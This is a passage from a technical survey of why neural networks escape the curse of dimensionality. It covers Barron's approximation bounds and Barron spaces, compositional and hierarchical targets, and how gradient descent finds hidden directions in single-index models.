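| Hidden units m | Network, at most | m fixed functions, at least | One fixed function per network parameter, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
| 10,000 | 0.0001 | 0.0007 | 0.0004 |
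| 100,000 | 0.00001 | 0.0004 | 0.00025 |

The last column gives the fairer comparison, because each hidden unit has 102 parameters and each fixed function has only one. At 1,000 units, the bounds don't prove any advantage for the network. At 100,000 units, a fixed basis of ten million functions has at least 25 times the network's error on some target. The fixed basis must cover nearly all the waves because any of them might be the target, while the network only needs units pointing along the waves that occur.

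### What the theorem leaves out

The bound is useful only if C_f is moderate. If the target has the form g(w·x), where w has length one, C_f is the same as for the one-variable function g. For the bell-shaped function e^(−|x|²/2), it is at most √d. But Barron warns that C_f is often exponentially large in d, for example for most functions that depend only on the distance from the origin. A product of one wave per variable, √2cos(x₁) · √2cos(x₂) · …, has a typical size of 1 but a C_f of √d · 2^(d/2), which is about 10¹⁶ in 100 dimensions. The bound depends on the square of C_f, so the theorem guarantees nothing useful below about 10³² units. Deeper networks can build some of these products from small parts.

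The construction also requires knowing the target, because the probabilities in step 1 come from the target's Fourier transform, which regression has to estimate.

*Nonlocal techniques for the analysis of deep ReLU neural network approximations* (2025) mentions a proof of Maurey's result that uses no random draws, but that proof also starts from a known function. Drawing the directions independently of the target would give a fixed basis, and the lower bound would apply again.

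The number of examples is less of an obstacle. Barron, in *Approximation and Estimation Bounds for Artificial Neural Networks*, added an estimation error of order (md/n)·log n for n examples. More units reduce the approximation error C_f²/m but increase the estimation error, and at the best balance the total is of order

C_f · √((d/n) · log n)

For a million examples in 100 dimensions, again with constants dropped, the best network has about 27C_f units and an error of 0.037C_f.

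The main gap in Barron's result is the computation needed to find the network. Building on a lemma by Lee Jones, Barron showed that adding one unit at a time, much as in projection pursuit, still achieves the 1/m rate. Each step shrinks the existing network slightly and adds the unit that reduces the error most. But each step is still a search with many local minima, and Barron knew of no algorithm that provably finishes in time polynomial in d. He wrote that he had avoided the curse of dimensionality "in terms of the accuracy of approximation but not in ...".

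### Finding a few directions among infinitely many

*Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality with Convex Neural Networks* (Bach, 2014) removes the local minima by imagining a network that contains every possible hidden unit. Training then sets only the output weights, and the training loss is convex in them. Bach limits the sum of their absolute values, as the lasso does. With n examples, some best solution uses at most n units, although nobody knows in advance which ones.

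Limiting the sum of the squared weights, instead of the sum of their absolute values, gives kernel regression, which cannot adapt its basis functions. Suppose the model is an average over N candidate units, each multiplied by its own weight. To reproduce a single unit, the model must give that unit a weight of N and all the others zero. The average absolute weight is then 1, however large N is, but the average squared weight is N. With infinitely many candidates, the squared penalty becomes infinite, so a kernel has to approximate one ReLU unit by spreading weight over many units that point in other directions.

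Suppose a network learns from n examples with d inputs each, and the target has bounded slope and depends only on s unknown weighted sums of the inputs. Bach proved an error bound of order √d · n^(−1/(s+3)) for this case, up to a logarithm. Without that structure, the bound is of order n^(−1/(d+3)), and the kernel version does no better than this even when the target has the structure. Halving the bound takes about 16 times as many examples if the target depends on one weighted sum, but about 10³¹ times as many in 100 dimensions without the structure. Adding an absolute-value penalty on the inner weights lets the method pick out a few relevant inputs even when inputs far outnumber examples.

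The difficulty returns when the algorithm chooses the next unit, because it must find the one whose output correlates best with the remaining error. For step units, this means finding the flat boundary that separates two groups of weighted points with the fewest mistakes. Finding the best unit, or even one within a constant factor of the best, is NP-hard, so no known algorithm can do it in polynomial time in every case. The same holds for ReLU units. Bach tried relaxed versions of the problem, but they needed a number of examples exponential in d. It remained open whether any polynomial-time method could keep the good bounds.

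NP-hardness concerns the worst arrangement of the data, and ordinary data may be easier. *Survey on algorithms for multi-index models* (Bruna and Hsu, 2025) reviews the case of Gaussian inputs and a target that depends on r directions. About dr/ε² examples are enough to determine the directions to within an error ε, but the method that achieves this searches a fine grid of all possible sets of directions. For one direction in 100 dimensions and ε = 0.1, the grid has roughly 10¹⁰⁰ candidates. The best efficient methods often need more examples than this minimum, and how many gradient descent needs depends on the shape of the target.

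### Barron spaces

C_f is an imperfect measure of what networks find easy. A function with finite C_f has a continuous derivative, so a single ReLU unit, which has a kink, has infinite C_f even though a network with one unit reproduces it exactly. *The Barron Space and the Flow-induced Function Spaces for Neural Network Models* (2019) introduced a class based on the networks themselves. A function belongs to this Barron space if it is an average of hidden units,

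f(x) = E[a · σ(w·x + b)]

over some probability distribution of a, w and b. For ReLU units, its Barron norm is the smallest possible average of |a| · (|w₁| + … + |w_d| + |b|). The unit σ(3x₁ − 4x₂ + 2), for example, has a norm of at most 9.

*Understanding Deep Neural Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning via $\epsilon$-Greedy Exploration* (2022) summarises why this is the natural function space for two-layer networks. Networks with m units and moderate weights approximate every function in the space with an error of order 1/m. Conversely, any continuous function that such networks approximate efficiently belongs to the space.

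Ordinary smoothness is a poor guide to whether a function belongs to the Barron space. *The Barron-Lipschitz Energy Gap and Depth Separation Phenomena in Scientific Machine Learning* (2026) notes that the slope of a Barron function never exceeds its Barron norm, but a bounded slope is far from sufficient for membership. *Curse of Dimensionality in Neural Network Optimization* proves that more than d/2 + 1 continuous derivatives guarantee membership but fewer than d/2 do not, so in 100 dimensions 52 derivatives are enough, while 49 leave membership uncertain.

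Targets outside the space can also take extremely long to learn. Under gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps, a two-layer network's weights can grow only slowly, so it takes a long time to fit a target that no network with moderate weights approximates well. For some targets with r < d/2 derivatives, reaching a squared error of ε takes a time of at least order (1/ε)^((d−2r)/(4r)). With d = 100, r = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is more than 10²⁴ units of time, regardless of the number of hidden units or examples.

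Schavemaker (2025), in *Does the Barron space really defy the curse of dimensionality?*, questions whether Barron's result escapes the curse. An error of m^(−1/2) is the usual rate for targets with d/2 derivatives. Barron's functions need not have that many, but Schavemaker proves that they have a different, hidden kind of smoothness. For example, a function of one weighted sum of the inputs may be rough in one direction, but it is constant in the other d − 1, and the usual count of derivatives reflects only the roughness. On this view, the curse is still there, and Barron's class avoids it by being very smooth in an unfamiliar sense. This changes the interpretation of Barron's result more than its practical consequence, because a fixed basis still can't exploit this smoothness.

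Schavemaker also points out that "Barron space" can mean either the functions that are averages of hidden units or the functions with a finite Fourier integral like C_f, often called spectral Barron functions. The two classes overlap but are not equal. A finite integral guarantees that a function is an average of ReLU units if the strengths are weighted by |ω|², but not if they are weighted by |ω|, as in Barron's original condition.

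Ma and Yang (2026), in *Minimax rates for learning spectral Barron functions by deep ReLU neural networks*, settled how fast any method can learn the spectral class. If the Fourier integral weights the strengths by (1 + |ω|)ˢ, the best possible squared error falls like

n^(−(d+2s)/(2d+2s))

up to logarithms, and deep ReLU networks attain this rate. With s = 1 and d = 100, halving the error takes about four times as many examples. For targets that merely have one bounded derivative, Stone's rate requires 2 × 10¹⁵ times as many. The result assumes that training finds the network with the lowest squared error on the examples, so it leaves the computational problem where Barron left it.

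Depth adds little for this class when d is large. Ma and Yang's deep networks with S non-zero parameters reach a squared error of about S^(−1−2s/d). For s = 1 and d = 100, this is S^(−1.02), hardly better than Barron's 1/m. Explaining what depth contributes requires a different class of targets. Barron spaces for deep networks remain less well understood than the two-layer version, and *Barron Smoothness for Layers in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) lists several competing definitions of them.

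## Does success come from targets built out of small parts?

A deep network computes in stages, which should help if the target also has stages. Take a function of eight inputs with the form

f(x₁, …, x₈) = h₇(h₅(h₁(x₁, x₂), h₂(x₃, x₄)), h₆(h₃(x₅, x₆), h₄(x₇, x₈)))

Each of the seven parts takes two numbers and returns one, so the calculation is like a knockout tournament with eight players and seven matches. If every part returns the larger of its two inputs, f returns the largest of the eight inputs. The output depends on every input, but no part handles more than two. A function is compositionally sparse if it consists of parts that each take at most k inputs, where k does not grow with d. Photographs and sentences seem to have this structure. Edges form eyes and ears, which form faces, and words form phrases, which form clauses.

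### Units and depth

Poggio, Mhaskar and colleagues (2016), in *Why and When Can Deep – but Not Shallow – Networks Avoid the Curse of Dimensionality*, compared two networks for targets with this binary tree form. One is a deep network wired like the tree, with a small group of hidden units in place of each part. The other is an ordinary two-layer network. If the parts have s bounded derivatives, an error of ε takes about

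(d − 1) · ε^(−2/s) units in the deep network, and ε^(−d/s) in the shallow one.

The shallow count is the usual one for smooth functions of d variables. The deep count is the sum from applying the same formula to each of the d − 1 parts, which have only two variables each. With s = 2 and ε = 0.1, a deep network needs 70 units for eight inputs, and a shallow one needs 10,000. For a hundred inputs, the deep network needs 990 units and the shallow one needs 10⁵⁰.

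These figures leave out constants, including the build-up of errors from one level to the next. If the slopes of each part with respect to its two inputs add up to at most 1, each level adds at most ε to the total error. A hundred inputs need seven levels, so each part must be seven times more accurate, and the deep network needs about 6,900 units instead of 990. If the slopes add up to 2, the error can double at each level, and the count rises to about 126,000. The network's connections don't have to match the target's tree exactly, as long as they include it.

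The comparison is less fair to shallow networks than it looks, because the figure of 10⁵⁰ is for the hardest smooth function of a hundred variables, and tree functions are only a small part of the class of smooth functions. For example, the sum x₁ + … + x₁₀₀ has tree form, and a shallow network can reproduce it with two ReLU units. Showing that depth is necessary requires a depth separation result, which identifies a specific function that shallow networks can't approximate efficiently.

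In 2015, Matus Telgarsky described a function, built by repeating one small part, that a deep network can compute with far fewer units than a shallow one. The part is the tent function, which rises from 0 to 1 and falls back to 0 on the interval from 0 to 1. Two ReLU units can compute it. Each time the tent function is applied again to its own output, the number of peaks doubles. After 20 applications there are 524,288 peaks, and a network with 20 layers and 40 hidden units can compute the result. Each peak has two straight sides, and a two-layer ReLU network with one input and N units has at most N + 1 straight pieces, so it needs about a million units to compute the same function.

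This example has one input, so it doesn't involve the curse of dimensionality. Ren, Dandi and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining*, point out that the example relies on extreme oscillation. Most other separation results compare two-layer networks with three-layer ones, and few address whether training can find the deeper network.

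### The number of examples

Compositional targets also need fewer examples. Bauer and Kohler (2019), in *On deep learning as a remedy for the curse of dimensionality*, proved this for least-squares fits of deep networks. If the parts take at most k inputs and have s derivatives, the squared error falls like

n^(−2s/(2s+k))

up to logarithms. This is Stone's rate with k in place of d. Johannes Schmidt-Hieber proved a similar result for ReLU networks in 2020 and allowed the parts to differ in smoothness. The hardest part, which combines many inputs with few derivatives, then sets the rate, provided that the parts above it have bounded slopes.

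For a binary tree with s = 2 and all constants set to one, reaching a squared error of 0.1 takes about 32 examples, compared with the 10²⁶ that Stone's rate gives for a hundred variables. The real reduction is smaller, because the constants still depend on d.

Schmidt-Hieber also showed that estimators built from wavelets, a fixed basis of short waves at many positions and scales, cannot benefit from this structure. For targets of the form h(x₁ + … + x_d), they do no better than Stone's rate for d variables. With s = 2 and d = 100, their error falls like n^(−0.04), while the best possible rate for such targets is n^(−0.8).

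But these theorems concern the network that fits the data best, and gradient descent may not find it. *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality in Deep Neural Networks* (2023) notes that a polynomial number of examples contains enough information to reconstruct a compositional task, but that standard optimisation algorithms cannot practically extract that information.

### An artificial grammar

To find out what gradient training can extract, Cagnetta, Petrini and colleagues (2023), in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data*, introduced the random hierarchy model. It generates artificial data from the label downwards, much as a grammar generates sentences:

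1. Pick a class label at random.
2. Replace it with a short sequence of symbols, chosen from m sequences that belong to that label.
3. Replace each symbol with one of its own m sequences of lower-level symbols.
4. Continue until there are L levels of replacement. The network receives only the bottom row and the label.

The rules are random but stay the same for the whole dataset. No two symbols at one level can produce the same sequence, so the bottom row determines everything above it. *Learn from your own latents and not from tokens* (Korchinski, Favero and Wyart, 2026) gives a small example in which the symbol α can become aab or aba, and a can become 000 or 101. The sequences 000 and 101 are synonyms because swapping one for the other never changes the label.

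Suppose there are eight classes and eight symbols at each level, and each symbol can become any of eight synonymous pairs. With three levels, an example has eight inputs, and all 8⁸ (about 17 million) possible strings occur, so the data don't lie on a low-dimensional surface. The target isn't smooth either, because changing one symbol can change the label, and it depends on all the inputs. If a network learns this target from few examples, the reason can't be low-dimensional data, smoothness or dependence on only a few inputs.

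Cagnetta and colleagues found that deep networks trained by SGD needed about C·mᴸ examples, where C is the number of classes, which is 4,096 in this case. A fourth level doubles the number of inputs to 16 and raises the number of possible strings to 2.8 × 10¹⁴, but the networks need only about 33,000 examples. For these settings, the number of examples needed grows like d³.

Two-layer networks needed a fixed share of all possible examples, a total that grows exponentially with d. These tests had only four inputs, so exponential growth in the number of examples needed is an extrapolation. Deep networks in the lazy regime were also subject to the curse of dimensionality, even when their architecture matched the tree.

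### Learning by counting

The formula C·mᴸ comes from comparing signal with noise. In the three-level example, each class can produce its first pair of symbols through 8³ = 512 sequences of choices. There are 64 possible pairs, so each pair arises in eight ways on average. Because the rules are random, this number typically varies by about √8, or 35% of the average, which makes some pairs more common in some classes than in others. Synonyms come from the same symbol, so they have exactly the same frequency as each other in every class, and a learner can identify them by counting.

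A finite training set gives only noisy estimates of these frequencies. There are 512 combinations of a class and a first pair, so P examples contain P/512 of each on average. The relative sampling noise is one over the square root of that number. It falls to the size of the signal when P/512 = 8, or P = 4,096.

Gradient descent can do this counting. Cagnetta and colleagues analysed a simplified two-layer network that receives only the first pair as input. After one step, the change in the hidden units' response to a pair depends only on how often the pair occurs with each label. Given enough data, synonyms produce the same response. A deeper network can then treat each pair as one symbol, which halves the length of the input for the next layer. In trained deep networks, the hidden layers stopped distinguishing between synonyms at about the number of examples where the test error fell.

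The researchers then chose rules that made every pair equally common in every class. The target still consisted of small parts arranged in the same tree, but deep convolutional networks did little better than chance, even when trained on more than 90% of all possible examples. Compositional sparsity is therefore not enough for learning. The lower parts must also have a detectable statistical relationship with the labels before the network has learned the upper parts.

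Ren and colleagues proved much of this account. They showed that a deep convolutional network can learn such a grammar from roughly mᴸ examples if the low-level symbols correlate with the labels and some further conditions hold. Their network groups its inputs as the tree does, and gradient descent trains one layer at a time. Each layer applies fixed random functions to its inputs and learns only how to weight them. Each layer is therefore a regression on a fixed basis, but the network as a whole adapts because each layer works with features that the layer below has learned.

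It is harder to say how closely real data resemble this model. For CIFAR-10, Cagnetta and colleagues guessed three levels and between 5 and 15 synonyms, which gives 1,250 to 34,000 examples, comparable to what modern networks need. But with five levels the same calculation gives 31,000 to 7.6 million, so the agreement depends heavily on the guessed number of levels.

### From labels to language

Language models learn by predicting the next token, without class labels. In the random hierarchy model, the correlation between two tokens weakens with each rule on the path connecting them in the tree. According to Korchinski and colleagues, learning the whole hierarchy by predicting tokens takes about v·mᴸ⁺¹ examples, where v is the number of symbols at each level.

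Much of this data requirement comes from the training method. Korchinski and colleagues proved that an algorithm that groups synonyms at one level, and then predicts those groups instead of the original tokens, needs only about v·m³ examples at any depth, up to logarithmic factors. For m = 8 and six levels, that is 4,096 times fewer examples. They built a network that achieved this scaling with gradient descent, and found the same scaling in data2vec, an existing method that trains a network to predict its own internal representations.

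Real sentences don't all have the same tree. *Deep Networks Learn to Parse Uniform-Depth Context-Free Languages from Local Statistics* (Parley, Cagnetta and Wyart, 2026) studies grammars in which each symbol becomes two or three others. Three levels then produce sentences of 8 to 27 tokens, and the network has to infer which tokens belong together. The same string can also have several possible trees. The paper's theory still predicts that the number of examples needed for learning grows only as a power of the typical sentence length, and tests on convolutional networks and transformers supported this prediction.

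Rules also differ in how often speakers use them. In *Grammar Sparsity Sets How Transformers Learn Random Languages*, Hernandez Moreno and Cagnetta (2026) gave the rules random, unequal probabilities and trained transformers to predict the last token of four. In dense grammars, where each symbol has many likely expansions, the network first learned to use the neighbouring token, in a time proportional to the vocabulary size V. It learned to use the two earlier tokens only after a time proportional to V³. In sparse grammars, where each symbol has few likely expansions, it learned to use all three tokens together in a time proportional to about √V. Doubling the vocabulary therefore makes the full task take eight times longer to learn in dense grammars and about 1.4 times longer in sparse ones, although the tree is the same.

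Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, applied the idea of detectable correlations to real text. They measured two properties:

- The correlation between tokens n places apart falls like n^(−β).
- The uncertainty about the next token, given the previous n, approaches its limit like n^(−γ).

With P training tokens, the sampling noise is about P^(−1/2), so a model can detect correlations up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)). If it makes good use of all the tokens within that distance, its excess loss, meaning the loss above its limit, falls like P^(−γ/(2β)). For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories, β is 0.88 and γ is 0.325, so the predicted exponent is 0.185. Ten times as much text extends the useful context 3.7 times and cuts the excess loss by 35%. For Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent is 0.141.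 Both predictions agreed with the learning curves of small language models.

This is good evidence that correlations limit how fast language models learn, but it doesn't explain how they avoid the curse of dimensionality. The number of possible contexts grows exponentially with their length, and the theory assumes that the network quickly learns to use them anyway. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues checked this assumption for contexts of up to 12 tokens, and expect it to fail for kernels and shallow networks. They estimated γ from the losses of trained models, so the prediction depends partly on trained networks, although several architectures gave similar values.

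### Locality and weight sharing

Convolutional networks suit compositional targets because they share weights across positions and because each unit receives input from only a small patch of the layer below, a property called locality.

Poggio and colleagues argue that locality matters far more than weight sharing for the size of the network. In the function of eight inputs, weight sharing would make h₁ to h₄ identical to one another and h₅ identical to h₆, leaving three different parts instead of seven. With 1,024 inputs, it would leave ten instead of 1,023. Locality splits the function into two-variable parts. With s = 2 and ε = 0.1, that reduces the number of units for 1,024 inputs from 10⁵¹² to about 10,000.

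How weight sharing affects the number of examples needed depends on the task. When networks predict labels in the random hierarchy model, it doesn't help with the first step, because averaging over positions reduces the signal and the noise by the same factor. Fully connected deep networks gave similar results to convolutional ones, so training can find the local structure even when it isn't built into the architecture.

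Weight sharing does help in predicting the last token. Cagnetta, Favero and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Representation Learning in Simple Hierarchical Languages*, predicted and confirmed that convolutional networks improve faster than transformers as training data grows. A convolutional network can learn from strongly correlated tokens and reuse what it learns at positions where the correlations are weaker.

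In 2020, Zhiyuan Li, Yi Zhang and Sanjeev Arora constructed a task that a convolutional network can learn from a constant number of examples, while a fully connected network with standard random starting weights needs on the order of d², where d is the input dimension. For a small colour image, d² is about 9 million. A suitable architecture can therefore greatly reduce the data needed, even when the alternative doesn't require exponentially many examples.

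### Does every computable function have this form?

Poggio (2026), in *A Perspective*, argues that every function a computer can evaluate efficiently is compositionally sparse. "Efficiently" means that the number of steps grows at most as a power of the number of input bits and of the digits of precision required. Each step involves only a few bits, so writing out all the steps gives a network of small parts, and a deep neural network can imitate each part.

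This argument requires a loose definition of compositional sparsity. Poggio first defines it with a fixed depth, but ten levels of two-input parts can use at most 1,024 inputs, far fewer than the pixels in a photograph. Later in the same paper, Poggio allows the depth to grow as a power of the number of inputs. Errors can then grow over many levels, so the small unit counts for a binary tree may not apply.

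Even with the looser definition, the claim is too general to explain what networks can learn, because every efficiently computable function meets that definition. These functions include parity (whether the number of ones in a string is odd) and cryptographic functions, which gradient training generally fails to learn from examples.

Compositional sparsity does explain why the number of examples needed doesn't have to grow exponentially with dimension. Take a circuit with a million logic gates that have two inputs each. Each gate takes 44 bits to describe, 4 for its type and 20 for the source of each input, so the whole circuit takes about 44 million. A standard counting argument then shows that, with about 300 million examples, any circuit of this size that fits them all will almost certainly be right on at least 90% of new inputs. The number of input variables hardly matters. But nobody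 knows an efficient way to find such a circuit in general, so the computation needed may still grow exponentially with dimension.

Poggio answers that training can learn the parts separately if the data show what each one does, and that next-token prediction provides such data. Text that spells out a calculation step by step does contain many intermediate results, but the data in ordinary regression contain only the final output. Ren and colleagues note that the random hierarchy model is also easy to learn if the hidden symbols are visible.

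Poggio also predicts that most of the weights in a transformer's feed-forward layers can be removed, leaving each unit with a small number of connections that doesn't grow with the width of the layer. Poggio cites reports of networks that still work after losing up to 99% of their weights. In a layer with 4,096 inputs, removing 99% would leave about 41 connections per unit. But a network with many redundant weights would survive such pruning even if its target weren't built out of small parts. A stronger test would check whether the number of remaining connections per unit stays the same as the layers get wider.

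### Learning as a search for programs

Some researchers who study how networks work internally go further and suggest that deep learning is a practical way to search for simple programs. The idea goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who proposed in the 1960s to predict by combining every program that reproduces the data, halving a program's weight for each extra bit of length. No computer can do this calculation exactly. These researchers hypothesize that gradient descent achieves something similar by adjusting a network's continuous weights.

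The best-understood example is a network that adds two numbers and gives the remainder after division by 113. Alethea Power and colleagues reported in 2022 that small networks trained on such tasks first memorise the training examples and only much later begin to answer new ones correctly. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a small transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and worked out its method from the weights:

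1. The network places each number a on a circle at an angle of k · a/113 of a full turn, by computing the sine and cosine of that angle. It does this for several whole numbers k.
2. It combines the sines and cosines of the two inputs through identities such as cos(A + B) = cos A cos B − sin A sin B, which gives the angle of the sum.
3. It scores each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and the angle of the sum. The correct answer gets the highest score for every k, while the scores of wrong answers tend to cancel when added up.

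For 100 + 50 and k = 1, the angles are 318.6° and 159.3°. They add up to 477.9°, which is 117.9° after subtracting a full turn. That is the angle for 37, the correct remainder.

This network learned an algorithm, which explains why it gives correct answers for new pairs. But the task has only two input numbers, so it provides little evidence about high dimension. Ziqian Zhong and colleagues found in 2023 that changing the architecture can lead a network to learn a different algorithm for the same task. In 2024 Neil Mallinar and colleagues showed that a kernel method that learns its own features can solve modular arithmetic in a similar way, so the result isn't unique to neural networks.

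Some evidence comes from networks that work with full-sized photographs. In 2020 Chris Olah and colleagues traced the connections inside InceptionV1, an image classifier, and found a unit that detects cars by combining the outputs of units for windows, wheels and car bodies. This arrangement resembles a compositional program, but researchers have explained only selected units in this way.

The program hypothesis is also much harder to test than the random hierarchy model, which predicts how many examples a network needs. There is no generally accepted method for determining which program a set of continuous weights represents, or how simple that program is. Without such a method, the hypothesis cannot predict which of two tasks a network will learn from fewer examples.

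## How does gradient descent find the directions that matter?

A network can beat a fixed basis when the target varies in only a few directions, but training first has to find them. Theorists study this search in its simplest form, with one hidden direction and inputs that give no clue to it. The inputs are d independent Gaussian variables with mean zero and variance one, so the data look the same from every side. The target is a single-index model

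f\*(x) = g(θ·x)

where θ is an unknown list of d numbers with length one, and g, the link function, is a curve in one variable. Because θ contains d unknown numbers, any method needs on the order of d examples. Some methods need vastly more.

### Hermite polynomials and the limits of kernels

Any link function with finite variance is a weighted sum of Hermite polynomials, scaled here so that the first four are 1, z, z² − 1 and z³ − 3z. To compare θ with another direction w of length one, let the overlap ρ = w·θ be the cosine of the angle between them. The product of a Hermite polynomial in w·x and one in θ·x averages to zero if their degrees differ, and to k!·ρᵏ if both have degree k. For z³ − 3z, the average is 6 if the directions coincide and 0.75 if they are 60 degrees apart.

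Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019) showed in *Linearized two-layers neural networks in high dimension* that, with fewer than about dᵖ examples, a rotation-invariant kernel does no better than a polynomial of degree p − 1. Their inputs lie on a sphere of radius √d, which is almost the same as Gaussian data when d is large. One of their target functions is z³ − 3z, where z is a single coordinate. A kernel predicts this target no better than a constant does until the number of examples approaches d³, which is 10⁹ for d = 1,000.

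On a sphere in 1,000 dimensions, there are about 167 million mutually orthogonal functions of exact degree three. A kernel model is a weighted sum of n functions, one for each training example, and the examples' positions don't depend on the hidden direction θ. Averaged over all possible hidden directions, the model can therefore capture at most n/167,000,000 of the target's variance, or 0.6% with a million examples.

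The theorem also covers fully connected networks of any depth in the lazy regime, where the hidden units barely change. Ghorbani and colleagues fitted lazy two-layer networks to a sum of such cubics, one per input, in simulations with 30 and 50 inputs. The networks predicted no better than a constant. A network whose hidden units were set by hand to point along the correct axes did much better, so the lazy networks failed because of their units' directions rather than a shortage of units.

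### How the output scale decides whether features change

Width alone does not make a network lazy. Misiakiewicz and Montanari (2023), in *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks*, discuss infinitely wide networks of both kinds. What matters is how far the hidden units must move to fit the data, which depends on the scale of the output. Suppose a network with m hidden units divides their sum by s:

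f(x) = (1/s) · [a₁σ(w₁·x) + … + aₘσ(wₘ·x)]

If training moves every unit by a small amount δ in a useful direction, the output changes by about mδ/s. Fitting labels of size one therefore requires δ to be about s/m.

When the network's output is divided by s = √m, the scaling that Ghorbani and colleagues describe for the lazy regime, each hidden unit's relative movement δ is about 1/√m. In a network with a million units, each one moves by about a thousandth of its size. These small movements add up to the right output, but each unit still points almost exactly where it started. With s = m, δ is about one, so the units have to turn substantially before the network fits anything. The learning rate must also be larger, because dividing the output by m shrinks each unit's gradient.

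Lénaïc Chizat, Edouard Oyallon and Francis Bach showed in 2018 that the same holds for almost any differentiable model, which becomes lazy when its output starts near zero and is multiplied by a large factor. This explains why the size of the multiplier determined whether the hidden units moved in the experiment by Simon and colleagues.

### The search, step by step

*Online stochastic gradient descent on non-convex losses from high-dimensional inference* (Ben Arous, Gheissari and Jagannath, 2020) analyses one-pass SGD, which uses a fresh example at every step. In the basic case, the model is a single hidden unit g(w·x) that already has the correct curve g, so training only has to turn w towards θ. The algorithm rescales w to length one after each step.

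Damian, Nichani and colleagues (2023), in *Smoothing the Landscape Boosts the Signal for SGD*, give a short calculation of how long this takes. For g(z) = z³ − 3z and d = 1,000, with small constant factors dropped, it goes as follows:

1. The squares of the d numbers in a random w add up to one, so each number is typically about 1/√d. The overlap with θ has the same size, about 0.032, which means that w starts at about 88 degrees from θ.
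2. The average product of the unit's output and the label is proportional to ρ³. The average gradient therefore pushes w towards θ with a strength of about ρ², or 0.001 at the start.
3. The gradient from a single example also has a random part of length about √d, or 32, nearly all of it in irrelevant directions. Too large a step would let this noise turn w away from θ. With the best step size, one example raises the overlap by about ρ³/(2d) on average, which is 1.6 × 10⁻⁸ at the start.
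4. The push gets stronger as the overlap grows. The first doubling, from 0.032 to 0.063, takes about 750,000 examples, the second 190,000 and the third 47,000. The whole climb takes about d², or a million.
5. Once the overlap is substantial, the remaining approach to θ takes only a number of examples proportional to d.

When w is close to θ, the remaining problem is a one-dimensional regression on w·x. If g is unknown, hidden units that share this direction but switch on at different thresholds can together approximate it, and linear regression gives their output weights. The number of examples this stage needs hardly depends on d.

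Ben Arous and colleagues prove that training succeeds on this target with about d²(log d)² examples (Theorem 1.3), and that the overlap stays close to zero throughout training with far fewer than d² (Theorem 1.4). In their simulations with 3,000 inputs, each run used 90 million examples, almost all of them during the search. When w started with an overlap of 0.5 instead, 1.5 million examples were plenty.

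The calculation assumes the initial overlap is positive. If it is negative, the gradient for this target moves the overlap to zero, where it stays. A network with many hidden units avoids this problem because about half of them start with a positive overlap.

### The information exponent

The shape of the link function g determines how long the search takes. The information exponent of g is the degree of the lowest non-constant polynomial in its Hermite expansion. If the exponent is k, the push towards θ is proportional to ρᵏ⁻¹.

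| Information exponent | Examples of g(z) | Push at the start, d = 1,000 | Examples for one-pass SGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | z, z³, ReLU, sigmoid | about 1 | d |
| 2 | z², \|z\| | 0.03 | d log d |
| 3 | z³ − 3z | 0.001 | d² |
| k, from 3 upwards | Hermite polynomial of degree k | d^(−(k−1)/2) | dᵏ⁻¹ |

The number of examples gradient descent needs to find the direction doesn't depend on the target's degree alone. The cube z³ equals (z³ − 3z) + 3z, and the linear part 3z reveals the direction almost at once, with about a thousand examples. Without that part, the target is z³ − 3z, which is also cubic but takes about a million. A kernel needs about d³ examples to learn either cubic fully, because the number it needs depends on the highest degree in the target.

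### Smoothing the loss

The gradient is small at the start because ρ³ is almost flat near zero. Damian and colleagues replaced the loss at w with its average over a ring of directions around w. For d = 1,000, the widest ring their theorem allows is about 80 degrees from w.

Ignoring the rescaling to length one, suppose that moving from w to a point on the ring changes the overlap by e, which is equally likely to be positive or negative. The average of (ρ + e)³ is then

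ρ³ + 3ρ · (average of e²)

The new term is proportional to the overlap ρ, so its slope does not vanish when ρ is tiny. Averaging also weakens the gradient, but it reduces the noise even more. Smoothing helps until the overlap reaches about d^(−1/4), or 0.18 for d = 1,000, after which the ordinary loss works well. Theorem 1 of the paper shows that SGD on the smoothed loss needs about d^(k/2) examples when the information exponent is k ≥ 3. For z³ − 3z, which has k = 3, that is about 32,000 examples at d = 1,000.

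The idea came from evidence that the random noise in ordinary SGD has a similar smoothing effect, but the theorem covers only explicit smoothing with a known link function.

For a large class of methods, d^(k/2) is also a lower limit on the number of examples. With the squared loss, the gradient depends on the label y only through products of y and a function of x. Theorem 2 of the same paper considers any method that learns from the data only through noisy averages of such products. If the noise is converted heuristically into a number of examples, the theorem implies that such a method needs about d^(k/2) examples unless it takes exponentially many averages. Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues conjectured in 2023 that SGD could not get below this limit even if it reused examples.

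### Using the same examples twice

Two papers disproved the conjecture in 2024. *The Benefits of Reusing Batches for Gradient Descent in Two-Layer Networks* (Dandi, Troiani et al., 2024) showed that two gradient steps on the same batch can reveal a direction that one-pass training misses.

Suppose a hidden unit σ(w·x) starts at w = 0. A gradient step on one example x with label y moves w to c·y·x for some constant c. If the second step uses the same example, the unit's weighted sum is w·x = c·y·|x|², which depends on the label. The gradient multiplies y by the slope of σ at that sum, so the second update contains terms such as y²x and y³x. On a fresh example, the weighted sum would contain almost no information about the new label.

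These powers of the label make the hidden direction easier to find. For the target y = z³ − 3z with z = θ·x, the average of y·z is 3 − 3 = 0. Labels are negative when z lies between 0 and √3 and positive beyond that, and the two contributions cancel. Cubing the labels gives large labels much more weight, so the contributions no longer cancel and the average of y³·z is 324. In effect, the second step works on a target with information exponent 1.

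In a simulation with 5,000 inputs and 15,000 examples, Dandi and colleagues trained one ReLU unit on this target. Two steps on the same batch gave the unit a clear overlap with θ, but fresh batches did not. The comparison puts one-pass training at a greater disadvantage than it appears to, because this unit would learn nothing from any number of fresh examples. A ReLU without a threshold is the sum of a linear function and an even function, so its average product with z³ − 3z is zero at every overlap.

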